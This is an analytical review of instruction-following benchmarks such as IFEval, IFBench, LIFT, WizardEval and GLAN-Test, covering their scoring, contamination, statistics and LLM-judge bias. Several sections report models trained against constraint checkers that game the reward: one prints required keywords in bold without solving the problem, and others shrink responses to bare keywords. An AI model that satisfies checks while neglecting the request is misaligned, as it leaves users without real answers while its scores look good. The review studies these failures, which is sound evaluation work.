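The checks do not cover whether an answer is correct. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the model must say who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, in less than 487 words. The program checks only the length, so it would accept any name, place and year. The summary of Raymond III's life could likewise pass if it were about someone else or entirely invented.

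A response can pass without attempting the request. Zhou and Shbita describe a prompt that asks for a story with dialogue and forbids using the letter "i" more than twice. The program only checks how often the letter appears, so a one-letter response passes. They also scored an imaginary model that answers "AAA" to every prompt. It got 17.55, close to the 19.72 listed for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

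### IFBench: 58 new types of constraint

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, and developers were generating training data from IFEval's own list of constraints. Developers usually remove IFEval's prompts from the training data as a precaution. For example, the developers of the Qwen model that passed 380 prompts tuned it partly on 12,000 examples from a dataset that, according to Zhou and Shbita, has the same structure as IFEval. They filtered out the prompts that overlapped with IFEval's, but not the types of constraint.

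Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, created IFBench to hold out the constraint types as well. They collected 58 new types, partly from users' accounts of constraints they had tried and partly by listing basic skills such as counting and copying. They added most of these to real user requests that had been left out of the public release of WildChat, a chat collection. People then checked that each constraint suited its request. The test has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each and uses IFEval's strict and loose scoring.

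Some of the new constraints are ordinary, such as keeping an answer within a range of word counts. Others are closer to word puzzles, such as using only words whose length is a prime number or writing twice as many statements as questions.

The researchers also wrote 29 further types for training, called IFTrain, and combined them with IFEval's 25. They then trained several models by reinforcement learning, using the checking programs to provide the reward. One was Tülu 3 8B DPO, an 8-billion-parameter model that already had instruction tuning and training on preferences between pairs of answers. Its scores changed as follows:

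| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5% | 21.3% |

The training data included IFEval's constraint types in other prompts, so the first row shows how well the model handles familiar constraints in new prompts. Training removed 59% of its errors on IFEval and 26% on IFBench, whose constraint types were not in the training data. With 300 prompts, the standard error is under 3 points, so the 19-point gain is far too large to be due to chance.

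But some of the held-out types are very similar to training types. Both lists include a constraint that requires a keyword at a specified position in a specified sentence, and both require palindromes, one in the training list and ten in IFBench. The gain on IFBench therefore probably overstates how well the model would do with constraints unlike any it was trained on.

### Following the constraint instead of the request

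The 12-point fall on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a model as the judge, suggests that the training made ordinary answers worse. Scores on standard tests of mathematics and knowledge fell by only 1 to 2 points, so the model had largely kept its abilities.

In one sample, the prompt gave a mathematics problem about the price of flowers and required certain keywords, highlighting and a minimum length. The model printed the keywords repeatedly in bold and did not solve the problem. In training, the checking program had rewarded it only for satisfying the constraints, whether or not it answered the question. When Pyatkin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate responses against the request without the constraints, it rated those from the model before this training higher.

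They tried to fix this by adding a quality score S from a reward model trained on preferences. If V is the reward from the checking program, the combined reward is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7,
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7,
- V if V ≤ 0.

A response that satisfies a constraint now receives a much higher reward if it is also a good answer. After 1,100 training steps, the model scored 31.6% on AlpacaEval 2, close to where it had started. It scored 86.1% on IFEval but only 30% on IFBench. This run may have been shorter than the main one, which could explain part of the drop from 44.6%. Still, the result suggests that the model achieved some of that higher score by neglecting the request.

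### Overfitting, or harder constraints?

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two tests that most models overfit IFEval, learning its 25 constraint types instead of a general ability to follow constraints. A gap would also appear if the new constraints were harder, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult ones. Before the extra training, the Tülu model scored 45.3% on IFBench's counting constraints and 7.0% on its constraints about word patterns. Overfitting to IFEval can't easily explain that difference, since both groups were new.

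GPT-4's original score also suggests that IFBench is harder than IFEval. Zhou and colleagues collected GPT-4's responses in November 2023, the month they released IFEval, so OpenAI could hardly have trained it on IFEval's constraints. It passed 76.9% of the prompts. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both much newer, scored below 50% on IFBench. If the two sets were equally hard, the newer models should have come closer to GPT-4's score even without training on IFBench's constraints.

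Experiments that change the training but keep the test the same give better evidence of overfitting, because the test's difficulty stays constant. In one, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the Tülu model on their 29 constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of IFEval's. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, while the IFBench score depended much less on how many they included. Training on IFEval's types therefore raises the IFEval score in particular.

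Another experiment changed the values in the constraints, for example by training a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing it on limits of 1 to 20. This model did consistently worse on IFEval than one trained on the test's range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as the one trained on the test's range, and often better.

The researchers also trained the model without one category of IFEval constraints at a time. Leaving out length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out case or format constraints made almost no difference. Skill with case and format may carry over from other constraints, or the model may have needed little practice with them, since it already followed 94.2% of format constraints before the training, compared with 68.6% of length constraints.

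A comparison of training methods gives the clearest sign that a large gain on IFEval can bring almost no gain on new types of constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues trained two copies of the same Tülu model on the same prompts, one with pairs of good and bad answers and the other by reinforcement learning. The first scored 79.7% on IFEval and the second 89.7%. On IFBench, which tests the new types, they scored 29.3% and 30.6%, a difference well within chance error.

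These results show that training can raise a model's IFEval score without improving its performance on other constraints much. They don't show how much this happened in models from other companies, whose training data is mostly secret. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores is probably due in large part to IFBench being harder, with overfitting explaining some of the rest. A direct test would be to run both sets on a model that wasn't trained on either kind of constraint.

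### Changing the wording but not the type

Overfitting can also mean memorising particular prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with IFEval++, which adds nine variants to every IFEval prompt. Three reword the prompt, three add a constraint that the program doesn't check, and three change a value or the task.

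OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts. It passed the original and all three rewordings in 90.4% of cases, so its accuracy on each set of rewordings was at least that high. The corresponding figure for changed values or tasks was 88.7%, so GPT-5 had clearly learned more than the wording of the 541 prompts.

Dong and colleagues emphasise a stricter measure, which counts a case only if the model passes all ten versions. GPT-5 scored 78.4% on this, down from 95.9%. A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only 66% of the time, so the lower score doesn't show that the variants were harder for GPT-5 than the originals. Zhou and Shbita cite a drop of up to 61.8% when prompts change. That figure compares the same two measures for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

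Smaller models seem sensitive to details. In a trial with Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues found that changing "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many responses fail.

Models may also struggle with simple constraints that go against their usual style. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests this with 1,012 questions in 23 domains, half in English and half in Chinese, graded by model judges. Some questions ask for advice on several points without lists or paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 scored 44.8% on the English questions about unusual formatting. There are only 41 of these, so the standard error is about 8 points, but the score is still low for such simple instructions. Tuning data is full of neatly formatted answers, and a model may overfit to that style and keep using it even when told not to. This would be a different problem from overfitting to IFEval.

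### Scores in 2026

IFEval now does little to separate the strongest models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, a release announcement from February 2026, gives both scores for six models, and Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives them for some smaller ones:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8% | 75.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 93.4% | 70.9% |
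| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.6% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.9% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.0% | 76.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.8% | 51.7% |

The first six models in the table score within 4 points of each other on IFEval, where a score of 93% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, but their IFBench scores span more than 18 points. The model with the highest IFEval score has 27 billion parameters, while its larger relative has 397 billion. IFEval scores may also have little room left to improve, since Dong and colleagues found and corrected flawed or ambiguous prompts in the original set.

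By August 2026, Qwen had dropped IFEval from the results it published with Qwen3.8 but kept IFBench. It reported IFBench scores of 82.8% for Qwen3.8-Max, 79.1% for Qwen3.7-Max, 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 63.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 62.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 trails Qwen3.7-Max by about 16 points on IFBench but leads it on every other test for which Qwen gives both scores. Qwen may have trained its models on constraints like IFBench's, or Fable 5 may give more weight to the request than to the constraint when the two conflict. IFTrain and IFBench are public, so IFBench's constraint types may not be new to recent models.

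### Checking the content as well

Newer tests are designed to reward a model for answering the request as well as for following constraints. In *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a document from a topic and usually an outline. When there is an outline, each constraint applies to one section, which might have to be in German or use "tournament" at least three times. Other constraints specify what the section must explain, and a model judge checks those. A response that meets every formatting constraint but contains nothing useful scores close to zero.

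LIFT's 784 tasks have up to 80 constraints each, compared with three in IFEval. GPT-5.5 averaged 96% on tasks with outlines but 71% on tasks without them, even though the tasks without outlines had far fewer constraints. In those tasks, every constraint applies to the whole document, as in IFEval and IFBench. The drawback of LIFT's approach is that a judge's opinion again affects the score. Its judge's agreement with human annotators was 0.73, where 1 is perfect.

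Goldstein and colleagues also compared training on IFTrain with training on their own tasks, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Test | Before | After IFTrain | After LIFT's training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2% | 76.4% | 72.3% |
| IFBench | 27.0% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| LIFT | 42.3% | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2% | 37.4% | 40.1% |
| ComplexBench | 32.4% | 31.6% | 32.7% |

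Each training set mainly improved results on the tests it resembled. Scores on AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither training set as closely, all changed by less than 2 points. LIFT's training set raised the score on LIFT by 40 points but the score on IFBench by less than 1, so it did not produce a general ability to follow constraints either.

The worst side effect of training on IFTrain was that the median response to a set of separate prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5, and some responses contained only the required keywords. Goldstein and colleagues saw no such collapse with their own training set, even in a version without outlines, which suggests that rewarding the content helped.

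IFBench widens the range of constraints but not subjects. Its requests come mostly from whatever WildChat users asked, and its results are grouped by type of constraint, with no separate score for law or medicine. LIFT takes its topics from a broad list of Wikipedia articles and checks some of the content, but it also reports scores by the number, type and placement of constraints. A model could therefore score higher on either test without improving in a particular subject, such as pharmacology.

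## The Evol-Instruct test set: 218 instructions for 29 skills

The Evol-Instruct test set contains 218 instructions, each labeled with one of 29 skills and a difficulty level from 1 to 10. Unlike IFEval and IFBench, it has separate scores for subjects such as law and chemistry, though most skills have only a few instructions. Researchers at Microsoft and Peking University released it in 2023 along with WizardLM, a tuned version of Meta's LLaMA model. Most of the answers are open-ended, so people or a model judge must compare them.

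### A training method and a test set with the same name

Evol-Instruct is also the name of a method for making tuning data. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *WizardLM*, started with 52,000 instructions and had ChatGPT rewrite them over four rounds. Each rewrite either made an instruction harder, for example by adding a constraint, or produced a rarer one from the same domain. They tuned WizardLM on 70,000 of the resulting 250,000 instructions.

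For the test set, the researchers collected instructions that people had written, rather than using this process. The instructions came from GitHub, Twitter, Reddit, Discord and ShareGPT, a site where users share their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers later renamed the set WizardEval.

The set holds out single instructions at most, not whole skills or subjects, and even that is doubtful for models tuned on ShareGPT data. Xu and colleagues tuned one version of WizardLM on rewritten ShareGPT instructions, and it scored 99.3% of ChatGPT's total on the test set, compared with 89.1% for the standard version. They describe no check for overlap between the ShareGPT data and the test set. The ShareGPT version also scored 11 points higher on AlpacaEval, so overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

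### The earlier test of 80 questions

The WizardLM researchers offered their test set as an improvement on the one used for Vicuna, another tuned version of LLaMA. LMSYS, a group of university researchers, announced that model in *Vicuna* (2023). GPT-4 wrote the 80 questions in Vicuna's test set, ten in each of eight categories that included roleplay, coding and mathematics, and rough numerical estimates. LMSYS wanted harder questions than those in an earlier test, used for Stanford's Alpaca model, because good chatbots could already answer them.

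A few weeks later, the first version of *WizardLM* (2023) criticised Vicuna's questions as too few, too easy and too narrow, counting nine skills among them. *Synthetic Data (Almost) from Scratch* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GLAN, made a similar criticism of the Evol-Instruct set, saying that its few hundred instructions could cover only a limited range of domains.

The Evol-Instruct set is broader than Vicuna's but has fewer instructions per skill, an average of 7.5 compared with Vicuna's ten questions per category. LMSYS again chose depth over breadth in its next test, MT-Bench. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), MT-Bench has eight categories of ten multi-turn questions. One category covers all of science and engineering, and another covers the humanities and social sciences.

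### How many instructions each skill has

Li and colleagues list each skill's share of the test set as a percentage. Multiplying by 218 and rounding gives the number of instructions, and the results add up to exactly 218:

| Instructions per skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| 19 | Mathematics |
| 18 | Code generation, writing |
| 12 to 15 | Computer science, reasoning, complex formats |
| 7 to 10 | Debugging, common sense, counterfactuals, multilingual tasks |
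| 6 | Roleplay, biology, technology, ethics |
| 5 | Law, medicine, physics, economy, literature, art, music, sport, entertainment, TruthfulQA (common false beliefs) |
| 4 | History, academic writing, toxicity |
| 2 | Chemistry |
| 1 | Philosophy |

Seven of the skills account for 105 instructions, nearly half the set, while 15 skills have five or fewer each. Some skills are subjects, some are types of task, such as roleplay, and others are possible faults in an answer, such as toxicity.

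The 2023 version of *WizardLM* prints one of the chemistry instructions, a multiple-choice question asking whether arsenic, cyanide, mercury or botulinum toxin is the most toxic to humans. WizardLM and ChatGPT correctly chose botulinum toxin, Vicuna chose cyanide and Alpaca chose mercury. Half of a model's chemistry score depends on this one fact, which a model guessing at random would get right a quarter of the time.

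The small counts also make the scores unstable. If a judge scores answers from 1 to 10, one answer that gets 1 instead of 10 lowers a skill's average by 9/n points, where n is the number of instructions for that skill. The drop is about 0.5 points in mathematics, 1.8 in law, 4.5 in chemistry and 9 in philosophy.

GLAN's results show how this affects a per-domain breakdown. Li and colleagues made GLAN by tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on generated homework questions, after removing any that appeared in their tests. The table shows GLAN's average score minus that of each of three other models, with GPT-4 as the judge. LLaMA2-7B had no instruction tuning.

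| Skill | Instructions | LLaMA2-7B | WizardLM-13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19 | 6.58 | 2.46 | −1.42 |
| Common sense | 9 | 6.50 | −0.92 | −2.78 |
| Law | 5 | 7.70 | 1.70 | 0.20 |
| Medicine | 5 | 3.90 | 0.15 | −1.25 |
| Chemistry | 2 | 9.50 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 11.00 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

GLAN appears to be better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at law, chemistry and philosophy, though it is worse overall, but these three results come from only eight instructions in total. In law, its average lead of 0.20 amounts to a total of one point across five answers. Li and colleagues conclude that GLAN is strong in mathematics, coding and reasoning but, based on nine instructions, falls slightly short on common sense.

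Counting skills has the same problem as averaging them. The 2023 version of *WizardLM* highlights that the model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's score on 17 of the 29 skills. Only ten skills have more than six instructions, so at least seven of those 17 results are based on six or fewer instructions.

### The claim that WizardLM beat ChatGPT on the hardest instructions

The same version reports a blind comparison in which ten human annotators ranked answers from four models. Over the whole set, they preferred the answers of WizardLM, then a 7-billion-parameter model, in 28.0% of cases and ChatGPT's in 40.8%. But on instructions with a difficulty of 8 or more, they preferred WizardLM's in 42.9% and ChatGPT's in 35.0%. The researchers presented this as evidence that their training method improves performance on complex instructions.

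Based on the difficulty shares that Li and colleagues published, about 63 of the 218 instructions have a difficulty of 8 or more. If each instruction received one verdict, the percentages correspond to roughly 27 wins, 22 losses and 14 ties for WizardLM.

A sign test shows whether a lead of five could easily be due to chance. It ignores the ties and asks how often 49 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 27 to 22. The probability is

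p = 2 × [C(49, 27) + C(49, 28) + … + C(49, 49)] / 2⁴⁹ ≈ 0.57,

where C(49, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in 49 tosses. This is the reference's own calculation, as the paper reports no significance test. Two equally good models would produce a gap this large more than half the time, so the result doesn't show that WizardLM was better. With 49 decided comparisons, it would have needed at least 32 wins for p to fall below 0.05.

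On the whole set, ChatGPT won about 89 comparisons and WizardLM won 61 (p ≈ 0.03 by the same test). On the easier instructions alone, ChatGPT won about 67 and WizardLM 34. WizardLM therefore won 55% of the decided comparisons on hard instructions and 34% on easier ones, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. This is some evidence that WizardLM did relatively better on hard instructions, which is a weaker claim than that it beat ChatGPT on them.

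GPT-4's scores on the hard instructions differed from the annotators' judgments, with WizardLM receiving about 88% of ChatGPT's score. The researchers suggested that people prefer tidy formatting and give extra credit for working code or correct mathematics.

It is also unclear how hard the "hard" instructions are. The researchers describe asking ChatGPT to rate difficulty from 1 to 10, and the question about poisons is at level 8. Xu and colleagues later checked such ratings on samples of tuning data. ChatGPT and human annotators agreed fairly well on which of two instructions was harder, but GPT-4 gave lower ratings. Instructions from the last round of rewriting averaged 7.08 from ChatGPT, 6.82 from people and 5.54 from GPT-4. Fewer instructions might have reached level 8 if GPT-4 had rated them.

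The published 2024 version omits the claim about the hardest instructions and reports human comparisons for a larger WizardLM with 13 billion parameters.

### How GPT-4 scores a pair of answers

The scoring method comes from Vicuna's test. GPT-4 receives a question with answers from two models and scores each answer out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna received 638 points over the 80 questions and ChatGPT received 693, which led to the claim that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. LMSYS warned that the method was not yet rigorous and that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. Mathematics, code generation and debugging make up 47 of the 218 Evol-Instruct instructions.

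GPT-4's bias towards the first answer affected Vicuna's test too. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reports that swapping the order of Vicuna's and ChatGPT's answers changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the 80 questions. The verdict changed on only four questions when Vicuna was compared with the much weaker Alpaca. Order seems to matter most when the answers are of similar quality.

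The WizardLM researchers alternated the order, putting their model's answer first on odd-numbered instructions and second on even-numbered ones. This roughly balances the bias over 218 instructions, but not in a skill with one or two. Li and colleagues instead had GPT-4 score every pair in both orders and averaged the results. If GLAN's answer gets a₁ when it comes first and a₂ when it comes second, and the other model's answer gets b₁ and b₂ in the same two rounds, the gap for that instruction is

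(a₁ + a₂)/2 − (b₁ + b₂)/2.

If GPT-4 gives 8 to whichever answer comes first and 7 to the other, each answer averages 7.5 over the two orders, and the gap is correctly zero. The published figure for a skill is the average gap over its instructions.

Other researchers score answers in both orders but count wins instead of averaging points. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), a model wins a question if it scores higher in both orders, or higher in one and equal in the other. A disastrous answer then counts no more against a model than a slightly worse one, whereas it can decide a whole skill's average. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* also counts wins, but pools the WizardLM instructions with four other test sets into one score. This avoids the problem of skills with very few instructions but loses the breakdown by skill.

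### Gaps larger than the scale allows

When answers are scored from 1 to 10, the average gap between two models cannot exceed 9, which would require one model to get 10 and the other 1 in both orders on every instruction. Yet Li and colleagues list gaps of 9.5 in chemistry and 11 in philosophy between GLAN and LLaMA2-7B.

If GPT-4 sometimes gave a score of 0, the limit would be 10, which would explain the chemistry figure but not the philosophy one. The researchers may instead have added the scores from the two orders rather than averaging them. The limit would then be 18, and the philosophy gap would be 5.5 on the intended scale. But the philosophy row contains gaps of 0.25 for other models, all from a single instruction. Averaging can produce such a gap if GPT-4 gives half points, as it did in Vicuna's test, while adding would require quarter points. If the researchers added the scores,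 they may have done so only for LLaMA2-7B.

That column also conflicts with the paper's results by difficulty. GLAN's average lead over LLaMA2-7B is 5.8 points when each skill is weighted by its number of instructions, but 5.4 when the ten difficulty levels are weighted the same way, although both tables cover the same 218 instructions. For the other models, the two calculations differ by less than 0.15 points.

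The overall scores in the skill table's bottom row are labelled as averages over the 29 skills, but they are averages over the ten difficulty levels, with every level counting equally. Level 5, with nine instructions, therefore counts as much as level 6, with 42. GLAN's overall lead over WizardLM-13B is 1.16 by this method but about 1.3 when every question counts equally.

The scale of the published gaps is therefore uncertain. A positive gap still means GPT-4 gave GLAN higher scores on balance, but a gap of 2 may not mean two points out of ten. The same is true of GLAN-Test, because Li and colleagues scored it the same way.

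## How GLAN-Test was built and what it holds out

GLAN-Test has 6,300 questions, 50 in each of 126 disciplines that range from mathematics and radiology to the tobacco industry. Li and colleagues created it in 2024 because they considered IFEval and the Evol-Instruct set, with only hundreds of instructions each, too narrow. They produced the questions with the same automated process that generated the training data for their own model, GLAN. The test therefore holds out individual questions from GLAN's training data, but not whole disciplines. OpenAI's models wrote the questions, supplied GLAN's training answers and graded the results, which may favour GLAN over some of its rivals.

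### From a taxonomy to a homework question

Methods such as Evol-Instruct start with existing instructions, so a domain that is missing from those is likely to be missing from the result. Li and colleagues started instead with a taxonomy, a tree of fields, sub-fields and disciplines, and generated questions in roughly the way a university plans its teaching:

1. GPT-4 proposed a taxonomy of human knowledge and skills. Human annotators voted on which parts to keep, and 126 disciplines remained.
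2. GPT-4 listed the subjects that a student of each discipline should learn, usually 100 to 200 of them.
3. GPT-4 wrote a syllabus for each subject, with 10 to 30 class sessions and about five key concepts per session.
4. A program picked one or two class sessions and some of their key concepts, and GPT-4 wrote a homework question about them.
5. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a faster OpenAI model, answered the training questions.

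In an invented example, radiology might include the subject of chest imaging, with a class session on the space around the lungs. The session's key concepts could include fluid in that space, trapped air and the patient's position. If the program picked fluid and position, GPT-4 might write a question about why an X-ray of a patient lying on their back can hide fluid around the lung, and which other view would reveal it.

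People took part only in the first step. Microsoft's open re-implementation of the process, *GLAN (Generalized Instruction Tuning)*, uses GPT-4o by default and likewise requires a human check only when a model has generated the list of disciplines. Li and colleagues describe no human check of the GLAN-Test questions, so some may rest on a false premise or have no clear answer.

The abstract of their 2025 journal version describes the same method and adds two cautions. The approach may inherit biases and errors from the models that generated the data, and the researchers tested it mainly on exam-style questions. They leave data quality control to future work.

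### Eight fields of very different sizes

Li and colleagues grouped the disciplines into five academic and three industrial fields. They give each field's share as a percentage, which corresponds to these numbers:

| Field | Disciplines | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Applied science | 53 | 2,650 |
| Humanities | 20 | 1,000 |
| Manufacturing | 16 | 800 |
| Services | 15 | 750 |
| Social science | 10 | 500 |
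| Natural science | 5 | 250 |
| Formal science | 4 | 200 |
| Agriculture | 3 | 150 |

Every discipline has 50 questions, so averaging over questions gives the same overall score as averaging over disciplines. But the taxonomy divides some subjects much more finely than others. About 30 disciplines belong to medicine and health, including separate ones for obstetrics and gynaecology, while physics, chemistry and law have one each. Health therefore accounts for roughly 1,500 questions and physics for 50, so being good at medicine raises a model's overall score far more than being good at physics.

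Some disciplines also overlap. The list separates film from the film industry and transportation from the transport industry, and it includes four disciplines concerned with religion. The test therefore covers fewer than 126 separate subjects, though it is still much broader than the Evol-Instruct set.

### Unseen questions from familiar class sessions

GLAN's training data came from the same 126 disciplines. A rough estimate shows how close it comes to the test. With 150 subjects per discipline and 20 class sessions per subject, the middle of each range, the number of sessions is

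126 × 150 × 20 = 378,000.

Li and colleagues generated 10 million training questions, or about 26 per class session if spread evenly (79 using the smallest numbers in both ranges, 13 using the largest). GLAN's training questions therefore probably covered the topic of almost every test question.

It may often have practised on the same concepts too. A session with five key concepts offers 31 combinations of one or more of them. Suppose every question drew on a single session and all combinations were equally likely. The chance that at least one of 26 training questions used exactly the same combination as a given test question would be

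1 − (30/31)²⁶ ≈ 0.57.

The true figure is probably lower, because some questions combine two sessions and so have many more possible combinations.

Two questions about the same concepts can still be quite different. In the radiology example, a training question might ask how to drain fluid from around the lung, which wouldn't give away the answer to the test question. Another might ask why doctors can miss such fluid on an X-ray of a patient lying flat, which is the test question in other words. Spiesberger and colleagues found that tuning on merely similar questions did not produce the gains they had seen with reworded test questions. GLAN's advantage from its training data therefore depends on how many of those 26 questions are equivalents, and nobody has published a count.

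Li and colleagues removed training examples that contained questions from the established benchmarks on which they tested GLAN, including those in the benchmarks' training sets. They then looked for signs that any remained. A model that has trained on a benchmark's training set should predict the answers there better than the answers in its test set. They compared the two on four benchmarks of mathematics and school science, using the average of −log p over the words, where p is the probability the model gives each word and a lower average means better prediction. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GLAN's values were 2.15 for the training set and 2.17 for the test set, a negligible gap. The values for Orca 2, a Microsoft model, were 1.01 and 1.14.

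This is reasonable evidence that GLAN had not trained on those four benchmarks. The researchers did not report the same comparison for GLAN-Test, though they could have run it on the 6,300 test questions and a sample of the training questions. They also did not report a search for reworded questions.

The other models in the comparison may have been tuned on radiology, but not on GLAN's syllabuses or its ten million homework questions. When GLAN outscores one of them, the gap reflects differences in both ability in the discipline and practice with this kind of question.

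Li and colleagues argue that GLAN-Test's broad coverage makes it effective for assessing generalisation. For GLAN, this can only mean generalisation to new questions, because they intended its training data to cover every discipline, leaving none to hold out. Holding out a discipline, as Wei and colleagues held out task clusters for FLAN, would also have meant removing related material from other disciplines. Calculus, for example, appears in both mathematics and physics.

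GLAN was trained on homework from all 126 disciplines, so this training can't easily explain why it does much better in some than in others. Differences between disciplines are therefore more informative than the overall lead, provided the grading is equally fair in all of them.

### An audit of a Korean version

A published similarity check would help show how independent the test questions are. Kim (2026), in *GLAN-QnA-KR*, ran one on a Korean dataset of 303,581 questions and answers. Kim generated the dataset with GLAN's method and Phi-3.5-MoE, a Microsoft model. Its 1,084 "disciplines" include cell biology and grant writing, so they are closer to GLAN's subjects than to GLAN's 126 disciplines.

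Kim compared a sample of 20,000 questions with 2,500 items from seven Korean test sets. Kim first compared their wording by dividing the number of three-character sequences that two texts share by the number that occur in either text. Kim treated two texts as near-duplicates if they scored 0.8 or more, and the highest score was 0.163.

The second comparison used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The closest match for a typical test item scored between 0.81 and 0.84 out of 1, depending on the test set. Kim attributes these scores to the method generally finding unrelated Korean texts similar. Only one item had a match above 0.90.

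Kim concludes that the dataset is substantially free of contamination from these tests. But the sample contained only 6.6% of the dataset's questions, so it would usually miss a test item's only duplicate. If 44 of the 2,500 test items each had one duplicate in the dataset, the sample would have a 5% chance of including none of the duplicates. It is therefore unlikely that more than about 2% of the items have a duplicate that these methods can recognise. As Kim acknowledges, both comparisons could also miss a thoroughly reworded question.

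The seven test sets came from other researchers, whereas GLAN-Test came from the same process as GLAN's training data. Kim's search for repeats within the Korean dataset is therefore a closer comparison. Kim found one exact duplicate in the whole dataset and no near-duplicates in a sample of 5,000 questions, so exact repeats seem to be rare with this method. However, GLAN's training set is 33 times as large, and Kim's search compared only wording, so it would have missed two versions of the radiology question. An audit of GLAN-Test would need to compare each test question with about 79,000 training questions in its discipline, by meaning as well as wording.

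### When the judge is related to the teacher

The second problem with GLAN-Test is the grading. GLAN was trained on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and GPT-4 then compared its answers with those of other models, using the same protocol as on the Evol-Instruct set. If GLAN has picked up GPT-3.5 Turbo's style and GPT-4 rates that style more highly, GLAN will score higher without giving better answers.

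Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from GLAN's, measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had three "teacher" models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They tuned one copy of the pretrained model Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the teachers judge the resulting "students" against each other.

On the test set AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1% of cases. Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%. Averaged over the two judges, GPT-4o's student won 45.95% of the time and Gemini's won 54.05%. Each judge put its own student 9.15 points above that student's average. The researchers express this as a preference leakage score:

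(9.15/45.95 + 9.15/54.05)/2 = 18.4%.

When the two students are about equally good, the score is close to the difference between the judges' win rates, which is 18.3 points here.

The average score on two test sets was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Results with Qwen2.5-14B students were similar. Each score describes a pair of judges, so it doesn't show which judge is biased. On 100 questions that people had also judged, Gemini had the strongest bias towards its students and Llama had the weakest.

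Li, Sun and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training answers. They did this with the GPT-4o and Gemini students:

| Relation of the answer writer to the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Tuned on the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Tuned on the judge's answers to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | 8.9% |
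| Same family, older version as judge | 2.8% |

The last row is probably the closest to GLAN's case, so the effect on GLAN could be small. In that row, GPT-4o wrote the training answers and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged one side of the comparison, while for GLAN an older GPT model wrote the answers and a newer one judged. The match is imperfect because an older judge may also be worse at noticing differences in style, which would lower the score.

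Some other results suggest a larger effect. GLAN learned by reproducing its teacher's answers, the method that produced the 23.6% score. Training on preferences between pairs of answers reduced the score to 5.2%. Smaller students also tended to have higher scores, and GLAN has only 7 billion parameters.

The effect was weakest on mathematics and stronger on more subjective questions, such as those about writing. If the same is true of GLAN-Test, GPT-4 may favour GLAN more in literature than in mathematics. This would make differences between disciplines less reliable, since the grading would not be equally fair in all of them.

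Style seems to be a large part of the cause. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer in 82.4% of cases. Using another model to rewrite the answers in a different style lowered the score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, and changing only the format lowered it to 9.8%.

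### Judges and their own families

GLAN-Test also compares GLAN with GPT-4, so in those comparisons the judge grades its own answers. A judge may rate its own answers highly because they are good, which makes bias hard to measure. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), one of several attempts to separate bias from answer quality, proposes subtracting a trusted reference judgment of each answer from the judge's score.

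In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had different judges grade the same answers. They collected 9,312 verdicts from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge graded its own answers, but each graded answers from another member of its family. A win counted as one point and a tie as half a point for each side.

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available points, while the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average. The 7.6-point difference is a sign of bias. Qwen's answers were also the strongest, which explains much of the 16-point gap between the Qwen judge's scores for Qwen and its scores for the other families, so that gap overstates the bias. The Yi judge also gave its own family about 7.6 points more than the other judges did, but comparing its scores across families would suggest no bias, because Yi's answers were the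 weakest.

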